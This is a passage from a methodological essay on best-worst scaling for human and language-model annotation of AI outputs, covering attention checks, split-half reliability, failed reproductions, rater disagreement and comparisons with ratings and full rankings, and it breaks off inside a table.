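A repeated set should appear again much later and in a new order, so that annotators can't just remember where they clicked. In one experiment in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, 166 people judged how distinctive 30 faces were, then judged them again an average of 5.7 days later.

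Shuffling the order in every set also lets researchers detect whether annotators favor a position. In 600 sets of six, each position should win about 100 times, give or take 18. If the top left picture wins 130 times, some annotators are probably clicking there without looking. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in AI responses, annotators chose the left-hand version in about 51% of decided comparisons, and this figure varied between annotators no more than it would by chance.

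Overlapping sets make it possible to test consistency without repeating any sets, because a careless annotator will create cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In the earlier design with seven bicycles in seven sets of three, 28 groups of three pictures could form a cycle. An annotator who chose at random would turn a quarter of them, or seven, into cycles on average. But a single mistake may create no cycle, as the earlier example showed, so this test is better at revealing carelessness than small mistakes.

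Kendall's coefficient of consistency turns the number of cycles into a score from 0 to 1. *Framing effects in factors influencing health professional staff decisions* used it for a survey in which each person compared all 28 pairs of eight items. Of 60 people in a random subsample, 94% scored at least 0.70, which corresponds to at most six of a possible 20 cycles. A score of 0.30 is not evidence of consistency, because random answers would produce 14 cycles on average, which gives that same score.

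Researchers can also look at how widely one person's scores spread. Someone with a clear order of preference keeps picking the same items as best and worst, while a random clicker's picks tend to cancel out. If we subtract worst picks from best picks for each of the seven bicycles, square the results and add them up, a perfectly consistent annotator scores 28 and a random clicker about 14. *Outcome preferences of older people with multiple chronic conditions and hypertension* uses this measure and notes that a low value can mean either that people misunderstood the survey or that they found the outcomes similarly worrying. Likewise, an annotator who understands the task can get a low value if six bicycles are equally good.

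### Finding random clickers

Hollis devised a compliance check that compares each person's choices with the scores from everyone's data. In a laboratory test, each participant saw 1,040 words once each, in sets of four, and judged either how pleasant they were or at what age people learn them. Someone choosing at random should match the scores about 50% of the time. The median participant matched them 96.9% of the time. The researchers removed anyone below 56.5%, the upper limit they expected from random guessing. This excluded three of 180 people, who scored 50.0%, 53.1% and 53.5%.

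The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/260, so each set apparently counted as a match if the word picked as best scored higher than the word picked as worst. This is an easy test, because those two words are usually far apart. Someone who judged half of the sets carefully and clicked randomly through the rest would match about 73% of the time and pass comfortably. If someone confused the two buttons, they would match about 3% of the time, and the researchers could reverse their answers.

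The check is also circular, because each person's choices help to determine the scores. This hardly matters with 110 people, but it matters a great deal with two. Suppose two annotators click at random on the same sets of six pictures, and each picture appears in only one set. The first annotator's choices give the "best" picture one point and the "worst" picture minus one. The second annotator can cancel this lead only by reversing both picks, which happens in one of 30 sets. The first annotator's random choices therefore match the scores 96.7% of the time, which is almost exactly the laboratory median.

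A developer can fix this by comparing each annotator's choices with scores computed only from everyone else's. Random clickers' agreement then drops to about 50%. People with unusual taste also score low, so before removing anyone, a developer should check whether they answer repeated sets consistently, as someone with unusual but stable taste would and a random clicker would not.

Known-answer questions avoid the circularity. *Valence without meaning* asked people to judge invented words and added four sets of real words, each with one clearly positive word, one clearly negative word and four neutral words. The researchers removed 27 of 194 people for making more than one mistake on these sets. Someone clicking at random would almost never pass, because the chance of getting both picks right in a set is only 1 in 30.

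For online workers, Hollis's team used 42 test sets per dimension and accepted the two most plausible answers for best and for worst. Workers saw eight test sets on their first page and one on each later page, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed more than 30% of the test sets. About 30% of workers failed, compared with fewer than 2% of the laboratory participants, who took a different test. During the first 5,000 answers, the researchers kept adjusting the accepted answers to match the majority's choices, so that the test would not simply enforce their own intuitions.

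Such questions are harder to write for matters of taste. For HPSv3, the predecessor of *HPSv3++*, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and applicants had to agree with the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing would pass less than 1% of the time. But the artists' "convergence rate" was 80%. If that means a typical artist gives the accepted answer 80% of the time, more than a third of artists would fail the test too. This kind of test selects people who share the artists' taste, which may not be what the developer wants.

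### Whether the scores reproduce

Split-half reliability estimates how similar the scores would be if a second group of annotators repeated the work. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the annotators at random into two halves. If different annotators saw different outputs, divide each group separately.
2. Score every output using only the first half's choices, then score every output again using only the second half's.
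3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of scores.
4. Repeat this with new random halves, at least 100 times, and average the correlations.
5. If the final scores will use all the data, correct the average upwards, since each half contains only half of the choices.

The last step uses the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns a correlation r between halves into

2r / (1 + r)

For the invented words, the correlation of 0.59 between halves becomes 0.74. Papers need to state which figure they report, because the difference is large.

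The correlation also depends on what the researchers divide. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) divided participants in 10,000 random ways, as in the steps above. Kiritchenko and Mohammad instead divided the answers to each set of words, and repeated this 100 times. One person's answers can then end up in both halves, and any quirk of that person makes the halves more alike. Both halves also contain the same sets, so if a bicycle happens to appear only with excellent rivals, its score is too low in both halves and the correlation doesn't reveal the problem. Dividing the sets as well as the annotators would expose it, if each half still has enough sets.

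High reliability is also weaker evidence of consistency when there are few outputs. In *LLMAdBench*, each half of the data gave preferences for just four advertising positions, so the reliability was the corrected correlation between two lists of four numbers. Two unrelated lists of four normally distributed numbers correlate above 0.8 one time in ten. With hundreds of outputs, a correlation that high would almost never occur by chance.

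Reliability can be high even when annotators often disagree on individual sets. Suppose 60% of annotators find picture B more faithful than picture C. Two annotators then agree about the pair only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), barely more often than by chance. But if 100 annotators vote, B wins about 97% of the time, so two groups of 100 would almost always reach the same result.

The same happens with scores. If scores based on one appearance per output correlate at only 0.2, the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.91 for scores based on 40 appearances, which is the number in each half when ten people judge every set and each output appears in eight sets. Averaging reduces the effect of annotators' individual errors, but it doesn't make any single label more dependable. A developer who trains a model on single choices therefore needs to know the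 agreement between annotators, while one who publishes average scores needs to know the split-half reliability.

Reliability also depends on how much the pictures in the pool differ in quality. If the true scores vary as much as the errors, the correlation between halves is 0.5. If we add much better and much worse pictures until the standard deviation of the true scores doubles, their variance quadruples and the correlation rises to 0.8, even though the annotators are no more careful. A pool that mixes pictures from a 2022 image model and a current one can therefore have excellent reliability even if annotators can't tell the current model's pictures apart.

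Researchers can't tell from these figures whether the scores measure the intended quality. They need evidence from outside the best-worst choices. In another experiment on faces, people first made best-worst choices about attractiveness and then ranked several groups of three taken from the same faces. The scores predicted each person's rankings, but this is a weak test because the two tasks are so similar. For the bicycles, a developer could take a good picture, change only the sign from OPEN to OPNE and add both versions to the pool. The altered version should score lower on faithfulness and almost the same on visual quality. If both scores drop equally, annotators are not judging the two dimensions separately.

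### A reproduction that reversed the ranking

Repeating a whole study is a harder test than split-half reliability, which uses one round of annotation with one set of instructions and one way of recruiting people. *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of an experiment that Ratish Puduppully and Mirella Lapata published in 2021. The repeat was part of ReproHum, a project to repeat human evaluations of language systems. Crowdworkers compared basketball game summaries written by four computer systems and a human, judging their grammaticality, coherence and repetition. They compared ten pairs of summaries for each of 20 games, and each pair received three judgements per dimension, for a total of 1,800.

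*Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Arvan and Parde, 2023) repeated the same experiment at a second laboratory. The scores, which range from −100 to 100, differed most for a simple system that fills facts into fixed templates.

| | Original | First reproduction | Second reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template system, grammaticality | −61.67 | 17.08 | −23.33 |
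| Template system, coherence | −52.92 | 25.42 | −20.00 |
| Template system, repetition | −36.67 | 43.75 | −5.83 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.20 | −0.01 |

The template system was the worst in the original study and the best in the first reproduction, on all three dimensions. The rank correlation between the two studies' scores for the five sources was slightly negative on each dimension. The second laboratory found even less agreement between annotators, yet its scores correlated with the original ones at 0.90. Much of that correlation comes from the template system being last both times. Without it, the correlation over the remaining 12 scores is about 0.72. The second laboratory also found much smaller differences between systems than the original study did.

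Nobody knows why the first reproduction got the opposite result. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suspect that both their study and the original were too small, and estimate that the design had only a 64% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The two summaries in each pair always appeared in the same order. Workers chose the first 944 times and the second 841 times, but the effect of order was not significant in a statistical model. Many workers answered only a few questions, so some never saw an attention check, and there were no attention checks for grammaticality.

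The checks could also bias the results. On coherence, both laboratories barred workers from later batches if they preferred a template summary to the human one. But the template system was one of the systems being evaluated, so the check removed people for disagreeing with the original result. The second laboratory also barred everyone the first had excluded, which may have pushed its results towards the original ranking. Known-answer questions should use outputs that are not part of the comparison.

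Each set in the experiment contained only two summaries, the smallest size possible for best-worst scaling, so the results can't show whether choices among four or six outputs reproduce better. The experiment mainly shows that with three crowdsourced judgements per pair and little control over who answers, repeating the annotation may not reproduce even the difference between the best and worst systems.

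### Stable rankings and unstable labels

The second reproduction found a similar ranking despite almost no agreement on individual pairs. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found the same pattern when comparing experts with crowdworkers. Jha used MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models, with two experts and two crowdworkers judging each pair. The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs. Among the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

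But the ranking of the six models was identical for both groups, because most of the reversals cancelled out. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by only about two percentage points. The identical ranking was partly luck, since two of the models were so close that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that if the models were spread evenly over the same range, switching groups would change at least one model's rank in 28% of cases with six models, 86% with ten and more than 99.9% with 20. A stable ranking of a few models therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are reliable enough for training.

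High agreement across many prompts can also hide weak agreement within each one. Suppose two pictures for an easy prompt have true scores of 8 and 9, and two for a hard prompt have true scores of 2 and 3. An automatic judge gives the first pair 9 and 8 and the second pair 3 and 2. Its scores correlate with the true ones at 0.95 because they separate the easy prompt from the hard one, but they rank the worse picture higher in both pairs.

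*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its grades correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. We calculate from these figures that agreement about responses to the same prompt accounts for only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Choosing by GPT-5's grades selected the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random.

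To measure agreement within prompts, researchers can subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its outputs before calculating the correlation. In the single-set design, annotators compare only outputs for the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts can't inflate agreement on the best and worst picks. The problem returns when a developer tests a reward model's scores on outputs from many prompts at once.

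Agreement can also be high on individual pairs but lower on averages. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues had a language model compare documents for the same search query. On one standard test, it ordered 87% of the document pairs with different grades the same way professional assessors did. But the average scores for different queries correlated with people's average grades at only 0.54, because each query had its own scale. Putting the queries on a common scale raised the correlation to 0.80. Developers therefore need to check agreement at the level where they will use the scores, whether that is pairs or averages.

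### Error or taste

Low agreement can come from carelessness or from annotators having consistent but different preferences. Suppose half of the annotators prefer photographic bicycles and half prefer painted ones, and each picks their favourite kind 90% of the time. An annotator who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer in 82% of cases, but two randomly chosen annotators agree only 50% of the time. If everyone clicked at random, both figures would be 50%, so the only way to distinguish the two situations is to show the same annotator some sets more than once.

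*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used repeated pairs for this reason. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable when the same pair came back in reverse order, but agreement between annotators was low for meaning and overall similarity. Annotators seem to have differed in their standards but applied them consistently.

Majority votes can also show that annotators' tastes differ. If one annotator ranks three pictures A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, although each annotator has a clear order. Random answers also produce such cycles, so researchers need to compare the number they find with the number expected by chance.

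*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for graphic design. Two groups of five professional designers compared four AI-generated designs per prompt on nine criteria. The researchers measured how similar the designers' rankings were, how large the majorities were and how often majority preferences formed a cycle. On every criterion, at least two of the three measures differed from random rating, but agreement was only moderate, close to people's agreement about food and films and well below their agreement about photographic images. The designers agreed roughly twice as much about typography and spatial accuracy as about colour harmony, which fits the earlier contrast between faithfulness and visual quality.

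Many projects nevertheless treat all disagreement as noise. For *TIT-Score* (2025), 15 annotators judged each pair of images. An image won if at least eight people expressed a preference and at least 75% of those chose it. Experienced reviewers decided most other cases, and pairs that remained unclear counted as ties. HPSv3 had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair, and kept an annotated pair for training only if its confidence level was above 95%. The HPDv3++ filter uses automatic judges rather than more people, but it too can discard a legitimate minority view.

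Discarding disputed labels makes sense for faithfulness, where most disagreements are mistakes. For visual quality, a vote of eight to seven may be accurate because people's tastes differ. A model trained only on pairs with large majorities gets no examples of these close votes, so it doesn't learn how common the minority's taste is.

Removing people who answer inconsistently carries a similar risk. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, a survey of 161 people, 77% gave the same answer when a question was repeated. The researchers kept the rest, partly because such tests can't reliably identify irrational answers and excluding people who fail them may remove valid preferences. Leaving them out did not change the relative importance of the factors in the survey. It is better to run the analysis both ways, as they did, than to assume that everyone who fails a test was careless.

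When known groups of annotators differ, they deserve separate scores. In the survey by MacKenzie and colleagues, researchers never picked flexible ways of communicating as most important, and picked them as least important 90 times. Patients and caregivers picked them as most important 15 times and as least important 43 times. An average over both groups would not describe the views of either group. Designers and ordinary users could differ in the same way when judging the bicycles, and the developer would then have to decide whose taste the model should learn.

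That decision is possible only if the dataset includes who made each choice. Jha wanted to repeat the comparison of experts and crowdworkers on two further datasets but could not, because one had only one person judging each conversation and the other contained average scores without any record of the annotators. Developers should publish the individual choices with an anonymous code for each annotator, and have several people judge at least some of the sets.

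## Best and worst choices compared with absolute scores

Researchers can run the same consistency checks on absolute scores, which lets them compare the two formats. The usual argument for best-worst choices has four premises:

- Annotators use the same scale differently. One gives a good bicycle picture a 5, while another saves the 5 for a masterpiece.
- Each annotator's own use of the scale drifts. A picture that earned a 4 in the morning gets a 3 in the afternoon.
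- Scores bunch together. If an annotator gives five of the six bicycles a 4, the grades hardly separate them.
- Direct comparison avoids all three problems because it needs no scale.

If all this is true, best-worst choices should give more reliable scores for the same amount of work.

### How well the premises hold up

When annotators use a scale differently, the harm depends on which outputs each one grades. Suppose one annotator always grades a point lower than another. If both grade all six bicycles, the stricter annotator lowers every average by half a point and the order stays the same. If they grade three pictures each, the lenient annotator's pictures gain a full point over the others just because of who graded them. A developer can correct for this by subtracting each annotator's average from their grades, as long as every annotator sees a random mix of outputs. But this also removes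 real differences between annotators. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* points out that one person may genuinely be more trusting of faces than another.

People can also agree closely when they rate items on a scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate 3,207 words and phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The correlation between each worker's ratings and the average of everyone else's was 0.9 on average and at least 0.8 for every worker. Correlation doesn't change if one worker rates every term lower by the same amount, so the workers agreed on the order of the terms but not necessarily on the numbers.

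The evidence for drift comes from the same experiment. Workers rated 180 of the terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart, and changed their rating 37% of the time, more often after longer gaps. Changed ratings moved by 1.27 points on average, so the average change over all repeats was only about half a point on a nine-point scale.

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* cites this experiment by Kiritchenko and Mohammad as evidence that people are more consistent over time with best-worst choices than with ratings, but the experiment repeated only the ratings. The repeated set in the survey about research on children's pain showed that people change their best-worst answers too.

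Absolute scores do bunch together. In *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) had four linguists look for bias in 107 sentences from messages praising colleagues. In one method, the linguists assigned categories of bias, and each sentence's score was the share of linguists who found any. With those scores, 33% of the sentences tied for the lowest, compared with 11% when the linguists made best-worst choices. Bunching isn't always a fault, though. If all six bicycles are good, six 4s describe them accurately. Averaging several people's grades also separates outputs, as overlapping sets do.

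Annotators who pick the best and worst outputs don't have to assign scores, but they still need standards for judging them. An annotator can still change their mind about whether a crooked letter is worse than a melted wheel. Their choices also depend on which other outputs are in the set, and they may favour outputs for irrelevant reasons, such as length.

### Equal answers, unequal work

To compare the methods, Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected about 64,000 ratings, 20 for each term, and the same number of best-worst choices from sets of four terms. The split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider for phrases that are harder to judge:

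| Terms | Best-worst choices | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Negated phrases | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Correlations are usually lower in groups of similar terms, which explains part of the fall in both columns. But both methods were tested on the same terms, and the correlation fell much more for ratings than for best-worst choices. This is encouraging for using best-worst annotation on AI outputs, which are also complex and often close in quality.

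The best-worst choices reached a reliability of 0.95 with 30% as many answers as the ratings needed, using three sets for every term in the pool compared with ten ratings per term. But the answers don't take equal time, because a rating concerns one term, while a best-worst choice requires reading four terms and clicking twice. With three sets of four for every term, each term appeared 12 times, so the two methods were about equally efficient in how often someone had to read a term.

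Best-worst choices save time only if each one takes less than 3.3 times as long as a rating. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort each task took. The linguists in Glenn and colleagues' study spent an average of 60 seconds on a set of four sentences and 25 seconds on categorising one sentence, a ratio of 2.4. The best-worst task still took them about 3.5 hours, compared with 45 minutes for categorising, because they judged about two sets per sentence. Categorising is also a different task from rating, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

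Best-worst choices probably save work when the items are single words, because these take little time to read. But reading four 500-word answers takes about four times as long as reading one, so the saving is likely to disappear.

In a single-set design, an annotator with six bicycle pictures for one prompt has to look at all six whether the task is to grade them or to pick the best and worst. Picking requires two decisions instead of six, so it should be faster, but it leaves the other four pictures unlabelled.

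The face studies in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* have a similar imbalance. In two experiments, people judged about 30 faces twice, several days apart. Some rated each face from 1 to 9, while others picked the most and least distinctive, or trustworthy, face in each of about 30 sets. For distinctiveness, the correlation between each person's scores in the two sessions averaged 0.66 for best-worst choices and 0.53 for ratings. For trustworthiness, the averages were 0.76 and 0.63.

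Everyone gave about 30 answers per session, but each face appeared in five or six best-worst sets and was rated only once. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two ratings per face would raise the reliability of the ratings from 0.53 to 0.69 and from 0.63 to 0.77, slightly above the best-worst figures. This assumes people would judge each face afresh the second time instead of remembering their first rating.

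The advantage was smaller for averages over many people. The researchers estimated how well one group's average scores would agree with those of another group of the same size. For distinctiveness, the estimates for groups of eight were 0.70 with best-worst choices and 0.66 with ratings, so eight people making best-worst choices were about as reliable as ten people giving ratings. For groups of 50, the estimates were 0.95 and 0.93.

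### Whether the scores are more accurate

Researchers tested accuracy using recognition times for the 1,040 words that laboratory participants and online workers had judged. For example, people recognise a word faster if they learned it early, so better estimates of when people learn a word should predict recognition times better.

The researchers compared their best-worst scores with older scores for the same words. In the older studies, people had typed the age at which they learned each word, or rated the words on a five-point or nine-point scale. The table shows how strongly each set of scores correlated with recognition times, ignoring the direction:

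| Property | Best-worst choices | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Age at which people learn the word | 0.66 | 0.59 (typed ages) |
| Arousal | 0.16 | 0.04 (nine-point scale) |
| Concreteness | 0.23 | 0.21 (five-point scale) |
| Valence | 0.27 | 0.27 (nine-point scale) |

The clearest gain was for the age at which people learn a word, where best-worst scores explained 44% of the variation in recognition times, compared with 35% for ratings. But they agreed no better than ratings with data on when children know the words, which is a more direct test. For arousal, the advantage of best-worst scores disappeared when the researchers accounted for other properties of the words, such as length and frequency. Best-worst scores for concreteness did better on a second test, predicting how fast people decide whether a word is concrete or abstract. For valence, ratings did slightly better when both methods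 had plenty of data.

For arousal, adding more best-worst choices improved predictions, but adding more ratings did not. The researchers suggest that people rating one word at a time keep changing what they mean by arousal. They might think of fear for "snake" and excitement for "party", whereas seeing four words together pushes them towards a shared meaning. The same could happen with a vague dimension such as visual quality, where an annotator might grade one picture on its lighting and the next on its anatomy.

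The old and new scores came from different people, which could explain some of the differences. The scoring method probably doesn't explain them, because the predictions did not reliably improve when the researchers arranged the older answers into artificial sets of four and scored them like best-worst data.

In the face experiment with the ranking test, 389 people judged attractiveness with both methods. The average scores correlated at 0.99, so the choice of method made almost no difference for group averages. For individuals, the best-worst scores predicted each person's rankings better than the ratings did. But best-worst choices are also more similar to ranking, and each face appeared five times in the best-worst task but was rated only once.

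### Studies in which ratings did better

The most unfavourable result for best-worst choices comes from texts written by language models. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, had four models answer a question about a page from the intranet of their institute, Fraunhofer IIS in Germany. They selected a good and a bad answer from each model, for a total of eight texts. Twenty people judged the texts, five with each method. The researchers then estimated how many people each method would need to detect differences between the texts reliably, and what this would cost at €12 an hour:

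| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best-worst choices | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

Most of the cost difference comes from the number of people needed. If best-worst choices also needed only 13 people, they would cost about €99. The researchers had to estimate the 13 and the 153 from five participants per method, and one unusual participant can change either estimate a great deal. They acknowledge that five people are too few to compare the models meaningfully, but consider them enough to estimate costs. This seems too optimistic, since the cost depends on how large the differences between the texts appear to be.

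The times are stronger evidence against best-worst choices. People who rated the texts covered ten criteria in 26 minutes, or about 20 seconds per rating. People who made best-worst choices judged 28 sets of four on only two broad criteria, honesty and comprehensibility, and took about 82 seconds per set. A set therefore took about four times as long as a rating, above the break-even ratio of 3.3 from the experiment with words and phrases. Raters could read a text once and rate it on all ten criteria, which is an advantage when grading long outputs on many dimensions.

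The four methods mostly ranked the eight texts similarly, and all put GPT-4 first among the models. But the best-worst ranking for comprehensibility differed from the other three. That doesn't prove it wrong, and it was one of only two comprehensibility rankings that correlated significantly with the texts' similarity to a reference answer, though similarity is a poor measure of how easy a text is to understand.

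In March 2024, the researchers chose GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base to cover a wide range of ability. Some participants asked why they had to judge nonsensical texts. A five-point scale easily separates nonsense from a good answer, but current models' answers are usually much closer in quality. The results for negated phrases suggest that comparisons help most in these cases.

Ratings also had an advantage in one part of a later study of faces. In *Beyond Likert ratings*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021) had 73 children aged five and six and 72 adults judge how trustworthy 30 faces looked. The rating scale had five labelled points, illustrated with cups of increasing size. Both groups, however, were more consistent between sessions when they made best-worst choices. The children's group averages were also more reliable with best-worst choices, at 0.88 against 0.81, although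 the difference was not significant.

For the adults, ratings gave more reliable group averages than best-worst choices did (0.98 against 0.95). The paper calls this difference significant but gives the p-value only as below 0.25, so it's unclear how firm the result is. It does fit the earlier pattern, in which best-worst choices helped most with individual people's scores. A developer who averages over dozens of annotators has less to gain from best-worst choices than one who wants to know each annotator's preferences.

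### Pairwise choices against rubrics and ratings

Two studies from 2026 compared pairwise choices with absolute scores. Neither tested best-worst choices, so they are only indirect evidence. They are most relevant to sets of three, where choosing the best and worst determines the order of every pair.

For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge AI-written legal work, such as client emails and analyses of court filings. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions for each of 30 tasks. The lawyers then either compared the versions in pairs or scored each one with a rubric, a list of criteria that other legal experts had written for the task.

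The pairwise choices favoured the version with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while the rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Combining all the lawyers' judgements for a task produced an order that correlated with the intended one at 0.91 for pairwise choices and 0.15 for rubric scores. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. On about three-quarters of the individual rubric criteria, versions of different quality earned the same number of points.

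Much of the advantage may come from length, because the better versions tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which version was longer in 300 further pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the amount by which pairwise choices beat chance. If that holds for all the comparisons, removing the effect of length would leave a success rate of about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54%. But longer legal work can be better because it covers more exceptions, so not all of the effect of length is bias. Best-worst choices probably have the same weakness, since an annotator who sees four answers side by side notices at once which is longest.

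Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used simpler ratings and human-made art in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five dimensions. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement was 0.80 for pairwise choices and 0.70 for ratings, where 1 means all experts produce the same ranking. The gap tended to be larger on subjective dimensions such as artistic conception.

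The experts made 45,900 pairwise judgements but only 3,750 ratings, which would normally make the comparison unfair, so the researchers repeated the analysis with equal numbers of each. The pairwise choices still did better, which supports the premise that people agree more when they don't have to use a scale. This evidence is cleaner than the comparison between old and new scores for words because the same experts judged the same paintings using both methods.

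### Language models as annotators

A language model doesn't get tired, but its scores can still bunch together. In 2024, *You are an expert annotator* tested several formats on tweets that people had already scored for emotional intensity through best-worst choices. GPT-3.5 judged the tweets again, and the researchers correlated its scores with the human ones:

| Format | Average correlation with human scores |
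|---|---|
| Rating one tweet at a time | 0.62 |
| Rating four tweets at a time | 0.66 |
| Best-worst choices among four tweets | 0.78 |

These are the best results for each rating format. Showing GPT-3.5 four tweets at once helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from asking it to choose between tweets instead of giving numbers. A smaller model trained on the best-worst labels predicted human scores better than one trained on the ratings (0.74 against 0.67).

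However, the test favoured best-worst choices because the human scores came from the same method and the same sets of tweets, so any distortion from unbalanced sets affected both. When the researchers drew new sets and used 50% more of them, the correlation fell slightly, to 0.76.

A repeat of the experiment used news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100. Best-worst choices and ratings each did better on three of the six emotions. When GPT-3.5 judged all six emotions at once, as the original annotators had, ratings did better on five. Most headlines had low scores for every emotion. Ratings can reproduce that pattern, but best-worst choices spread the scores out even when nearly all the headlines are unemotional.

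In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found a way to improve the ratings themselves. They asked five open models to score political texts from 1 to 9, and the scores bunched around a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rated the negativity of most campaign advertisements as either 1 or 8. Pairwise choices by the same models gave better results than these plain scores.

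But a language model calculates a probability for every possible answer before it produces one. Licht and colleagues used these probabilities to compute a weighted average:

score = Σ P(s) × s / Σ P(s)

where s runs over the numbers from 1 to 9. If a model gives 8 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 10%, the plain score is 8, but the weighted score is 7.4. Two texts that both get a plain 8 can therefore get different weighted scores.

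With five examples in the prompt, the weighted scores generally matched or beat pairwise choices, even though the human scores used for comparison came from pairwise choices, which should have favoured that format. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the weighted scores correlated with the human scores at 0.92 for the advertisements, against 0.87 for pairwise choices, and at 0.66 against 0.56 for statements in Congress. Scoring also takes fewer requests, with one per text. For the pairwise choices, the researchers showed each pair in both orders to cancel position bias.

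The weighted average doesn't always help. Llama 3.3 70B put so much probability on its first choice that its weighted scores still bunched together. The researchers avoided having the models reason step by step, because earlier work had found that this can disturb the probabilities. Many current models reason before they answer, and commercial providers often reveal few or no probabilities, so developers may not be able to use the method with the strongest models.

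Yang and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, judge the same legal work as the lawyers, and later tested eight models in total. All eight favoured the version intended to be better more often in pairwise choices than in rubric scores. But GPT-5.4's rubric scores improved substantially when the researchers ignored the points it had deducted for faults, so part of the problem was how the rubric combined its criteria.

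The results suggest that the format matters less for language models than how developers use it. A developer could test both formats on a few hundred outputs that people have already judged. It is better to have human labels in more than one format, because a model tends to look better when its task resembles the one people did.

### What only absolute scores provide

Best-worst choices are relative, so they can rank six pictures without showing whether any of them is good enough to publish. A developer who wants to know what share of a model's pictures meets that standard needs absolute judgements or an anchor. For this purpose, even a rough estimate is more useful than a precise ranking.

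The difference matters most for rare faults. In a larger collection of messages at the company where Glenn and colleagues worked, about 11% of the sentences contained perceived bias. If annotators saw random sets of four sentences from this collection, about 64% of the sets (calculated from the unrounded share) would contain no biased sentence, but annotators would still have to pick the most and least biased sentence in each. For the same reason, when a model rarely produces dangerous instructions or invented citations, best-worst choices are an inefficient way to find them, and it is more direct to give each output a yes-or-no label.

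Absolute scores also allow comparisons across prompts. If annotators give the bicycle pictures an average of 4.2 for faithfulness and the pictures of crowded markets 2.6, the developer learns that the model does poorly with crowds. The scores may understate the difference if annotators grade difficult prompts more leniently. Best-worst choices within each prompt can't show it at all, because they only compare pictures made from the same prompt.

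Absolute scores also make it easier to add new outputs. A grade for a picture made next month can be compared with earlier grades if the annotators' standards haven't drifted. Glenn and colleagues point out that with best-worst choices, new data requires new sets that mix old and new items.

Developers can combine comparisons with absolute scores. Zhao and colleagues used pairwise choices to rank the paintings, then used the ratings that experts closely agreed on to place the ranking on a scale from 1 to 5. This also let them compare landscapes with figure paintings, even though the experts had only compared paintings within the same category. A developer using best-worst choices could do the same by having several annotators score a small sample of outputs from every kind of prompt.

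## Best and worst choices compared with full rankings

Full rankings share the main limitation of best-worst choices, since an annotator who ranks six bicycle pictures still hasn't said whether any of them is good enough to publish. A full ranking does order the four pictures that a best-worst choice leaves unmarked, so a developer has to decide whether that extra information is worth the annotator's time.

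The argument against full rankings is that people can easily pick out the best and worst pictures but find it hard to decide which of the others should be third and which fourth. If they have to decide anyway, their answers are mostly noise. On this view, annotators should mark only the best and worst and use the time they save to judge more sets.

### How much work a perfect judge would save

Imagine a judge who never makes a mistake and compares two outputs at a time. The earlier method for finding the best and worst of six pictures in seven comparisons works for any number of outputs. For K outputs, it takes at most

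⌈3K/2⌉ − 2

comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding up. To rank six outputs, the judge has to find the right one of 720 possible orders. Nine comparisons can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 orders, so a full ranking takes at least ten in the worst case. For twenty outputs, the same reasoning gives at least 62.

| Outputs | Comparisons for best and worst | Pairs settled | Comparisons for a full ranking | Pairs settled |
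|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
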